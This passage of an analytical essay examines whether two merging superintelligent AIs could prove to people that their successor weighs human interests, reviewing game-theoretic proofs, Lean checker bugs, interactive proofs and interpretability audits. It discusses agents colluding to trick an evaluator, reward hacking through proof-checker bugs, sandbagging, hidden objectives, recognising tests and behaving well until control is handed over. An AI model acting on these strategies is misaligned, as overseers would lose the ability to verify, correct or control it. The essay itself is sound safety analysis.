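Researchers wrote the programs in these proofs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They collected 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict from the code whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or meaningful class names. When random strings replaced all the names, it still scored 84.2%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do.

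The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, play against each other for ten rounds, writing a new program each round after seeing the opponent's previous one. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints often. They took some advantage of the cooperative copies but didn't do much better than their opponents overall. The code was readable in every game, so the experiment can't show whether readability held them back.

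Two findings make readable code look less useful for a merger. The first is that the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied mainly on how the opponent had played. A merger happens once, so there would be no earlier rounds to learn from.

Readable code also didn't always favour cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff maximisers took over completely in that game.

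### From a single move to a merger

DupocBot has to prove only that a short program will choose one particular move out of two. Before merging, an AI would want to know what goals an enormous system will pursue for as long as it runs, including in situations nobody has thought of and after it has rewritten itself. No proof in this literature comes close to establishing that.

Neural networks make this harder. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that two networks made of different numbers can behave the same way. Feeding one network's numbers into another takes a lot of computation, and it isn't clear what the second network could learn from them. They instead have language models write each player's strategy as ordinary code, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. So these experiments show that models can read short programs written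 by other models, but not that they can read the models themselves.

Rice's theorem also implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. This limit matters less for merging AIs because they need only one design that they can both prove things about, and they can choose it for that purpose. A successor whose goals are in a separate, fairly simple component would be much easier to check than a network whose goals are spread throughout. This fits Dai's expectation that AIs with cleaner designs will find merging easier.

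### When one AI is weaker or has secrets

The theory usually assumes that the two programs can read each other equally well, but real rivals may not be able to. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, a powerful American AI called Agent-5 and a weaker Chinese one agree to build a successor with a mixture of their values. The blogger Gatlen, in a reply to the forecast, finds this implausible because if Agent-5 is far more capable, the Chinese AI has no way to tell whether Agent-5 is deceiving it about the successor.

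Gatlen compares this to the problem of lemons in economics. People who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only a middling price, so owners of good cars don't sell. Suppose the weaker AI would get 40 from an honest merger, 0 from a rigged one, and 25 from staying out. It should agree only if it thinks the merger is at least 62.5% likely to be honest. If it puts the chance at 50%, an honest merger would have to be worth 50 to it, and the stronger AI may refuse to offer that much even if it is honest.

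Gatlen also expects combining values to be slow, and intuitively estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. The two AIs might prefer to gamble. Suppose a war had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 the winner, and a 10% chance of leaving its rival the winner. They could instead agree to delete one of themselves at random, with Agent-5 surviving 80% of the time, which would double each AI's chance of survival. This would be bad for humans who were counting on a term for human interests, because there would be no combined objective to include it in. But the AIs would still need a way to verify that the loser was deleted, and Gatlen doubts that they would have one.

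Gatlen's objection is weaker if the two AIs are close in ability, or if the less capable one can insist on a design simple enough for it to check. Checking would also take time, and Gatlen notes that human overseers might grow suspicious in the meantime. The objection applies fully to people, who are much further behind in ability.

Another drawback of reading each other's code is that it gives away secrets. Suppose the hardware AI has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning a war from 60% to 75%. If the hardware AI proves this by opening its code, the telescope AI learns how to defend against the weapon. If it keeps the secret, the telescope AI will offer it a weight of only 0.60, and the hardware AI may decide to fight instead.

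As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose letting programs disclose private information conditionally. The hardware AI could reveal its weapon only to a program that has already committed to raising its weight to 0.75 if the claim is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with this ability can reach agreements without a mediator that are efficient even in hindsight, meaning that once everything is known, no other outcome would have been better for one agent without being worse for another. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), explores cases where conditional disclosure can bring about full cooperation but unconditional disclosure can't.

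Conditional disclosure would make mergers easier, but it could also make them harder for outsiders to check. A checker may need to see the AIs' utility functions, and the AIs could show these only to each other. The AIs could agree to show people as well, but people would probably have to offer something in return.

### What people outside the deal can learn

DupocBot checks only how the other program will treat DupocBot. It would happily cooperate with a program that robs everyone else.

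Duclaux and colleagues worry about this. In their main application, the programs stand for AIs that are supposed to monitor each other on behalf of humans, and cooperation between them is collusion. They cite reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who design such safeguards should control how much the AIs can learn about each other.

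The transparency that lets two merging AIs rely on the agreed weights would also let them rely on a secret agreement to leave humans out. Publishing all their code so that anyone could check the weight given to human interests could help the AIs collude more than it helps people catch them, because the AIs are much better than people at reading code.

A program can make its cooperation depend on how the other program treats third parties. PrudentBot, another program from this literature, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and will also defect against a program that always defects. Similarly, a merging AI that valued people could refuse to hand over its resources until it had proved that the successor would protect people. But extra conditions make agreement harder. For two PrudentBots to cooperate, each has to prove that the other's search for a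 proof will fail when it meets the program that always defects. Nobody knows whether this can be proved within the length limit, and if it can't, the two PrudentBots defect against each other.

People would have trouble joining the agreement as a party of their own, because they can't easily make themselves readable to an AI. DupocBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify, so it treats a well-meaning program with tangled code just like a hostile one. A government has no source code that an AI could read to confirm that it will keep a promise, such as a promise not to switch the AI off. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could instead inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then cooperate by the same circular reasoning as two DupocBots. This might work between two companies, but each side has to understand what it inspects, and people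 probably wouldn't understand a superintelligence.

People are closer to the position of the player who can't tell two programs apart. The theorem about look-alike programs concerns two players in a small game, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the AIs could publish either of two successors, one with a term for human interests and one without, and people couldn't see any difference between them. People could consent, protest or try to cut the power, but they would have to respond to both successors in the same way, so the AIs would lose nothing by leaving the term out. To change that, people would need something more than the code to tell the two apart, such as a proof that a much weaker mind can check.

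## Proofs that a weaker checker can verify

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a pencil can confirm that 97 × 89 = 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 alone takes far longer. Mathematical proofs, too, are often easier to check than to find. If the merging AIs could prove that their successor gives weight to human interests, people would only need a reliable way to check the proof, even if they couldn't find it or follow it themselves.

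### What people still have to read

A proof from September 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents sent 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, the proof-checking language that Duclaux and colleagues also used, and verifying it. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, noted that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics.

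People do have to read the theorem's statement, which is far shorter than the proof. OpenAI's published collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two versions of the statement. In one, for every positive viscosity (the fluid's thickness) there are a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with limited energy lasts forever. Readers also have to check that words such as "smooth" are defined correctly in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording of the problem helps mathematicians with this, as does Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which sets out in Lean the four alternative statements that would settle the problem.

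*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates how much less work such formal proofs now take. An older rule of thumb allowed 40 hours of human work to formalize each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research page takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours it took. Two superintelligent AIs could therefore hardly cite the work of writing out a proof as a reason for not giving people one.

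A proof checker doesn't check the explanation that comes with a proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false argument for it. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, although the argument they had supplied was wrong.

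They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in OpenAI's paper needs control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching step in Lean needs five. The theorem holds either way, but Lean didn't check the argument in the paper. Two merging AIs would presumably publish a plain-language account of their proof, and people would have to treat that account as unchecked.

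### How far to trust the checker

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. A proof file can also contain instructions that take over the computer or change what the theorem's symbols mean. In the strictest procedure the reference recommends, people write the statement themselves in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then processes the submitted proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves exactly that statement. People who follow this procedure still rely on Lean's logic, its kernel (the core program that checks each step), comparator, the isolation, and their own wording of the statement.

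In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, even with comparator. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

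AI systems have benefited from such bugs before. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe one in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that let a Lean command report success when the kernel hadn't properly checked anything. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. The researchers expect AIs trained by reward to find and exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

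Mathematicians can tolerate this because they can withdraw a theorem when somebody finds the bug, but people can't withdraw a merger. An AI that discovered a bug could also keep it secret until the handover. The best defence is probably to have several small checkers, written separately, and to let people and other AIs attack them for years beforehand. A cheating AI would then need a single file that all of them wrongly accept. Kumar's file shows that this is possible with two checkers, at least if one is out of date, but each additional checker should make it harder.

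### Proofs that travel with a program

A merger needs a proof about a particular program. The closest existing model is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. It works like this:

1. The computer's owner publishes a rule that every program must obey.
2. The stranger sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
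3. The owner's software works out from the program's own code exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes it.

An attacker who alters the program in transit cannot make the checker accept one that breaks the rule, because the checker rejects any program for which the proof is not valid. If the proof is still valid for the altered program, that program obeys the rule too.

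In a merger, the two AIs would be the strangers and people would write the rule. The proof would then be about the merged system's actual code, not a description of it. But Necula's rules covered only things inside the computer, such as which parts of memory a program may use, while a rule about human interests has to refer to things outside it.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks a claim by asking random questions of a powerful prover that may be lying, rather than by reading a finished document. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

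Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical, and an AI says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours really differ, the AI can answer correctly every time. If they don't, and the AI can't see the coin, it can only guess, however intelligent it is, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and twenty times in a row about 1 in a million.

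The same approach works for very long computations. The prover's claim becomes a series of claims that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points, so a verifier who tests one point chosen at random from a million will catch a false claim at least 99.99% of the time. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer would take. These proofs need only one prover, whereas some later schemes use two competing provers.

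In the example with the balls, the verifier becomes convinced that they differ without learning which one is red. Cryptographers have developed this into zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim and reveal nothing else. With such a proof, the AIs could in principle show that human utility has a total coefficient of 0.05 across the whole objective while keeping their own utility functions private. That total would include any negative weight on human utility within the AIs' own functions, so they could not hide a dislike of people in the formula, even though people never saw it. However, the claim has to be exact, and people would still need to know that the system the AIs installed was the one covered by the proof.

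### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem therefore seems to make this kind of verification hopeless.

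To prove this, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program protects people, and suppose that a program that never produces any output doesn't count as protecting them. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like some system that does protect people. The new program protects people exactly when P finishes. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. If producing no output does count as protecting people, the same argument works with a harmful system in place of the protective one.

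The AIs can still choose a design that allows a proof. Suppose the merged system makes plans with an enormous, unreadable neural network, but can carry out a plan only after a ten-line filter has approved it. The filter rejects every plan in which the computed human share of resources is below one millionth. A person can prove from those ten lines that no approved plan has a smaller computed share, whatever happens inside the network. The proof also depends on the network being unable to change or bypass the filter.

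A checker can also reject every program that comes without a proof, though this excludes some safe programs. The AIs would have to settle on a provable design early. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviours can escape any efficient inspection of a finished system.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The filter limits the computed human share, which may not match what people receive. There is also no agreed formal statement of "gives weight to human interests", so the AIs could supply a valid proof of a different property.

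This happens even in mathematics, where words have exact definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automated checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, some repeated across variants. In 398 cases the software certified the fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

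Some of these faults come from Lean's conventions. For counting numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because no counting number is negative. Suppose a specification measures human welfare in counting numbers and requires that welfare after the merger minus welfare before it be at least 0. If welfare drops from 90 to 20, Lean computes 20 − 90 = 0 and the requirement holds. The AIs could therefore give a valid proof that the merged system meets this requirement, however far it reduced human welfare.

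A statement is also empty if its assumptions contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from a project that uses AI to translate mathematics into Lean. One formula seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a later review found that its assumptions couldn't all be true. The project now also replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion. A merger promise could fail in the same way if it applied only "when the merged system controls all resources and people control a tenth of them".

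The Navier–Stokes problem has an official wording, but it has also had doubtful formal versions. In a January 2026 online discussion among Lean users (Wieser, Vergo and Skrivan, 2026), Skrivan looked into a claimed solution that relied on a public Lean version of the problem. He remembered the collection that version came from as mostly AI-generated, with many faults.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is in general harder than determining whether a program will finish. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't stop people from getting a particular statement right, but they can't have a machine do the translation and assume it has kept their meaning.

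Proofs could still settle part of what a checker needs to know about a merger. If the merged system has an explicit formula for its objective, a proof could show that the formula contains a term for human utility, that the term has a fixed scale, and that no other term subtracts human utility. It couldn't show that the term refers to real human interests, because that depends on how symbols in the machine relate to people outside it. The formula alone also couldn't show whether the term changes what the system does, or whether a preference for keeping its hardware undisturbed cancels the term in practice. Any proof about these questions would have to start from assumptions about how the world works.

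### The argument over provably safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could supply such assumptions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Roman Yampolskiy, collects some early doubts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AI as generally capable as a person would stay close to its original goals, unless it was a hypothetical AI that needed an impossible amount of computing power.

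*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls provable safety the only path that guarantees control of advanced AI. It argues that even AIs whose workings nobody understands could be required to prove that each action they recommend is safe. This is attractive for a merger because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, although two superintelligences could still exploit a faulty checker or a careless specification.

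*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turned this ambition into a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out others. Where possible, it should also allow for more possibilities than can really occur.

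*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's authors, names two main critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson took supporters to be promising a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, who defends the approach, answered that it requires only a known limit on the risk.

This makes the approach more realistic, but a merged system might run for a very long time. A limit of one in a million per year would still allow a 63% chance of at least one violation over a million years, if the risk in each year is independent of the others. People would therefore need a limit on the total risk, or a yearly limit that shrinks quickly.

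Another objection is more damaging to the human term. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology broad enough to include everything people might do, or write a specification that stops AIs from exploiting it. A second comment there called the idea that people will be able to specify and verify any nontrivial safety property "risible".

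The progress of 2026 solves only part of this problem. Writing formal proofs now takes little effort, and Cook expects the same methods to help with practical jobs, such as checking that security policies are consistent or that a contract written as software can't create liability above a certain amount. These jobs are clearly defined from the start. Easier proofs don't help anyone define a good life or predict what will make people happy in a world that a superintelligence has rebuilt.

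Guarantees about physical outcomes look more promising. A guarantee that the Earth will keep receiving at least 99.9% of its current sunlight requires a good model of physics but hardly any psychology. The merged system could still harm people in other ways, so people would need a list of such guarantees and might leave out something important. Still, physicists understand sunlight much better than anyone understands welfare, so the critics' objection has less force here.

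### What the AIs would have to agree to build

For people to rely on a proof, the AIs would have to accept limits on their design before they began. They would need to put the merged system's objective, or a filter like the one above, in a separate component with an explicit formula, and ensure that no plan could bypass it. The formal promise to people would have to be short enough for them to read, and they would have to write its definitions themselves or have years to study them. The AIs would have to write the proof in a language whose checkers people already trust.

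The merged system will probably rewrite itself, and a proof about its first version doesn't automatically cover later ones. The AIs could build in a rule that no new version may run until a fixed checker has verified a proof that it keeps both the promise and the rule. If the first version keeps both, every later version will too, provided that the proof system never proves anything false. People would have to trust that it doesn't, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent proof system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

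The AIs might accept much of this out of self-interest, since a design that lets them prove their own shares are safe would probably let them prove the same about the human share. Most of the extra work would be making the promise to humans readable by people, since the AIs could leave their own terms in a form only they can follow.

The merged system would still need a way to turn facts about the world into a number for human welfare. Today the obvious candidate is a neural network trained on evidence about people. A proof could show that the merged system gives the network's output a weight of 0.05 in the total it acts on, but not that the output rises when people's lives get better. To find that out, people would have to look inside the network and test how it behaves.

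## Interpretability audits and behavioural tests of the finished system

Auditors of the merged system would have to check whether a vast neural network gives human welfare the promised weight of 0.01. Nobody has audited anything like this, but researchers do search today's language models for hidden goals, and they have run experiments to measure how often these searches succeed.

### What auditors can do with a neural network

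When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations contain what the network has computed so far, but a person can't read them directly.

A probe is a small program that learns to detect one thing in a system's activations. An auditor could collect activations from stories in which people do well and stories in which they do badly, then train a probe to tell them apart. Probes take little compute, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that they detect correlations, not causes. A probe could find information about human welfare in the activations of a system that ignores that information when making decisions.

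Sparse autoencoders are more useful when auditors don't know what to look for. They break activations down into features, each ideally standing for one recognisable idea, such as government regulation. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher in training when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, but nothing in this scoring requires the description to be true. The descriptions contain invented details, though these usually fit the theme of the text. For a text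 about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions.

Auditors can also change an activation and see how the model's output changes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of an activation suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into an activation, and steered the model with it. About half of the attempts worked, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

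Training data can also help explain a model's behaviour. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was convinced the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Two AIs could assemble a merged system from parts of themselves, so there might be no such training data to inspect. If there were, the AIs could doctor it before handing it over.

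### Blind audits of planted objectives

Researchers test these methods by giving a model a secret objective and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Their model's objective was to get high ratings from the automated systems that score answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' mistakes. Three of the four auditing teams could examine the model's internal numbers and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

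The experiment couldn't show whether the internal access or the training data mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents audit the same model. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations did better than those that couldn't, and they could succeed without the training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

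| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper AI that had the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
| A helper AI that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that wrote the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

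Varied prompting, which doesn't require looking inside the network, gave the best results. Tools that read activations helped with some models. One version of a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Ordinary conversation exposed this in 1 run out of 16, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles in 14. Two of the prompting methods exposed it in 15. Some tools made the results worse. For example, models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

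Auditing a merger would be easier in one way, because people would know exactly what they were looking for, whereas the agent often had good evidence but couldn't guess which behaviour it pointed to. But people would have to decide whether one particular claim was true, while the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) counted false alarms as errors. One team trained five models, two of which secretly underperformed on certain tests. The team could give the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and probe their activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models,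 it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

The auditors' best method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full ability of both underperformers. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, so it was better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. Probes for deception detected one real case, but they also responded to the double negatives.

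### Objectives that an AI has arranged itself

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on narrow material changes a small part of it and can leave readable traces. The training method also mattered greatly in their experiment. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents describing their behaviours. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

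Planting an objective carelessly can also make a model harder to interpret. *Pando* (2026) describes 720 models trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the original training had damaged many of these models' other abilities. They retrained 80 of them more gently. The models whose general abilities recovered most also became easier to interpret with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words. Some audits of planted objectives may therefore make interpretability look less useful than it would be on an undamaged model.

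None of these experiments involves an AI that has arranged its own internals to mislead auditors. Taylor's auditors lost to a team of three or four people, whereas two merging superintelligences would know every published auditing method and could test their design against all of them before showing it to anyone.

The two AIs also wouldn't need to hide much. Auditors can look for a planted objective because it has been added to the network, but if the AIs leave out the term for human interests, there is no such addition to find. Auditors would have to distinguish a real human term from a convincing imitation, such as a component that calculates human welfare accurately but has no effect on decisions.

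### From representing human interests to using them

An audit could aim to show that the merged system represents human interests, that it uses them when making decisions, or that it would keep doing so once nothing constrained it. Today's tools are best at showing representation, which is the least useful of the three because any system that has to predict people will represent what helps and harms them, whether or not its objective gives their interests any weight.

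Reading activations is a poor way to learn what a model bases its choices on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied ordinary behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

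In many experiments, researchers edited a feature inside a model and asked an AI agent to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or written descriptions of activations than with the conversation alone, although the same kinds of tools had helped in audits of planted objectives. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when an edit changed behaviour, the written descriptions explicitly gave the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor could similarly find that a merged system's activations represent both human welfare and a decision to build hardware, without learning whether human welfare affected the decision.

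Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit. They gave a small model 30 quiz questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from descriptions of its activations whether the mark had misled it. Their improved method made the descriptions better in many other ways but did not help with this. One explanation they suggest is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. If that is right, it would be hard to predict from the merged system's activations how it will behave after the handover.

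The leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediately practical work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent. Because of this change, auditors may have to wait longer for a complete account of a network, which would let them identify the term for human interests and its weight.

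Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the two AIs trained their successor to care about people, it might likewise do so only in situations that resemble the training. Superintelligences might be much better at this kind of training than Anthropic is, but they would have little reason to train in concern for human interests as carefully as concern for their own.

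### Choices that a weight of 0.01 can decide

Auditors who can run experiments can change what is at stake for people and see whether the system chooses differently, so they don't have to infer causes from activations. But if the system gives human interests only a small weight, most of its choices won't show whether it gives them any.

Suppose a merged system gives weights of 0.60 to hardware, 0.39 to telescopes and 0.01 to people, and could build a data centre on farmland. Building it would raise the hardware AI's utility by 0.001 and not affect telescopes, which adds 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 to the weighted sum. If losing the farmland lowers human utility by 0.05, the human term subtracts 0.0005 and the system builds the data centre. If it lowers human utility by 0.07, the human term subtracts 0.0007 and the system leaves the land alone. When a choice doesn't affect telescopes, the human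 term outweighs the hardware term only if human utility changes by more than 60 times as much as the hardware AI's.

The human term would rarely change the decision in a random set of choices. If each party's stake in each choice were a random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, a merged system that kept its promise would choose differently from one without a human term in about one choice in 240.

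Auditors therefore need near-ties, choices in which the hardware and telescope terms almost cancel out. A plan that gives the hardware AI 0.039 more and the telescope AI 0.060 less is an exact tie, because 0.60 × 0.039 and 0.39 × 0.060 both equal 0.0234. The human term then determines the choice, however small people's stake is. But the auditors would have to know both AIs' utility functions very precisely. Misjudging the hardware AI's stake by 0.001 could hide a human stake of up to 0.06.

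Testers could use the system's own choices to find the point at which it values two options equally. Suppose they offer it either a new telescope or a number of computers, and raise the number until it switches to the computers at 1,000. They then repeat the offer, but this time the computers would use up a village's water. If the system now switches at 1,050, it values the village's water at 50 computers. If it still switches at 1,000, it gives the village no detectable weight.

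This test measures the total effect of human interests, after any rescaling or cancellation elsewhere in the objective. It has to involve people who can't retaliate, because a system that cared only about hardware might also give up 50 computers to avoid sabotage. To convert the 50 computers into a weight comparable with the promised 0.01, auditors would need to know how much utility the hardware AI assigns to them and how much human utility the water represents.

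### When the system recognises the test

A merged system without a human term could pass these tests by acting as if it had one whenever it might be under observation. Near-ties make this easy, since by design the other parties have little to lose. In the farmland example, the system loses only 0.0006 by sparing the land. Suppose people would cancel the handover if the system failed the test, and it would lose 0.5 as a result. It should then spare the land whenever it thinks the chance of being tested is above 0.0006/0.5, or about one in 800.

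Current models can already recognise tests much better than that strategy requires. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of real use. Given one random record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models and 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best, and stronger models have been released since.

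A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of unspoken suspicion in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. These signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Nobody can check the descriptions directly against what the model believed, but both differences are what we would expect if the descriptions reflected real suspicion.

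A system that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they believed they were observed. It also cites evidence that models that say they are being tested don't behave very differently as a result. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but a merged system would have much more to gain from behaving differently when it suspected a test.

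Publishing good tests can make them less effective. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research from May and June 2026, reports that training models on texts about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer on benchmarks. The two AIs will probably have read everything written about testing mergers. Even to a system that had not, a long series of choices in which hardware and telescopes are almost equally attractive would look suspicious.

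The same round-up reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately. But before the handover, the merged system would have no real decisions of its own to replay. Auditors could present it with decisions the two original AIs once faced, but those AIs would probably supply the records.

### When nothing constrains the system

A merged system could also favour people in decisions it knows to be real only because they can still stop the handover. It would lose that reason once it took control, which is when people most need it to give weight to their interests.

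Auditors could stage a false handover and watch what the system does when it appears to be free. This might catch a careless system, but a patient one could keep treating people well for a few more years until it was sure the handover was real. It would lose very little by waiting if it planned to run for billions of years.

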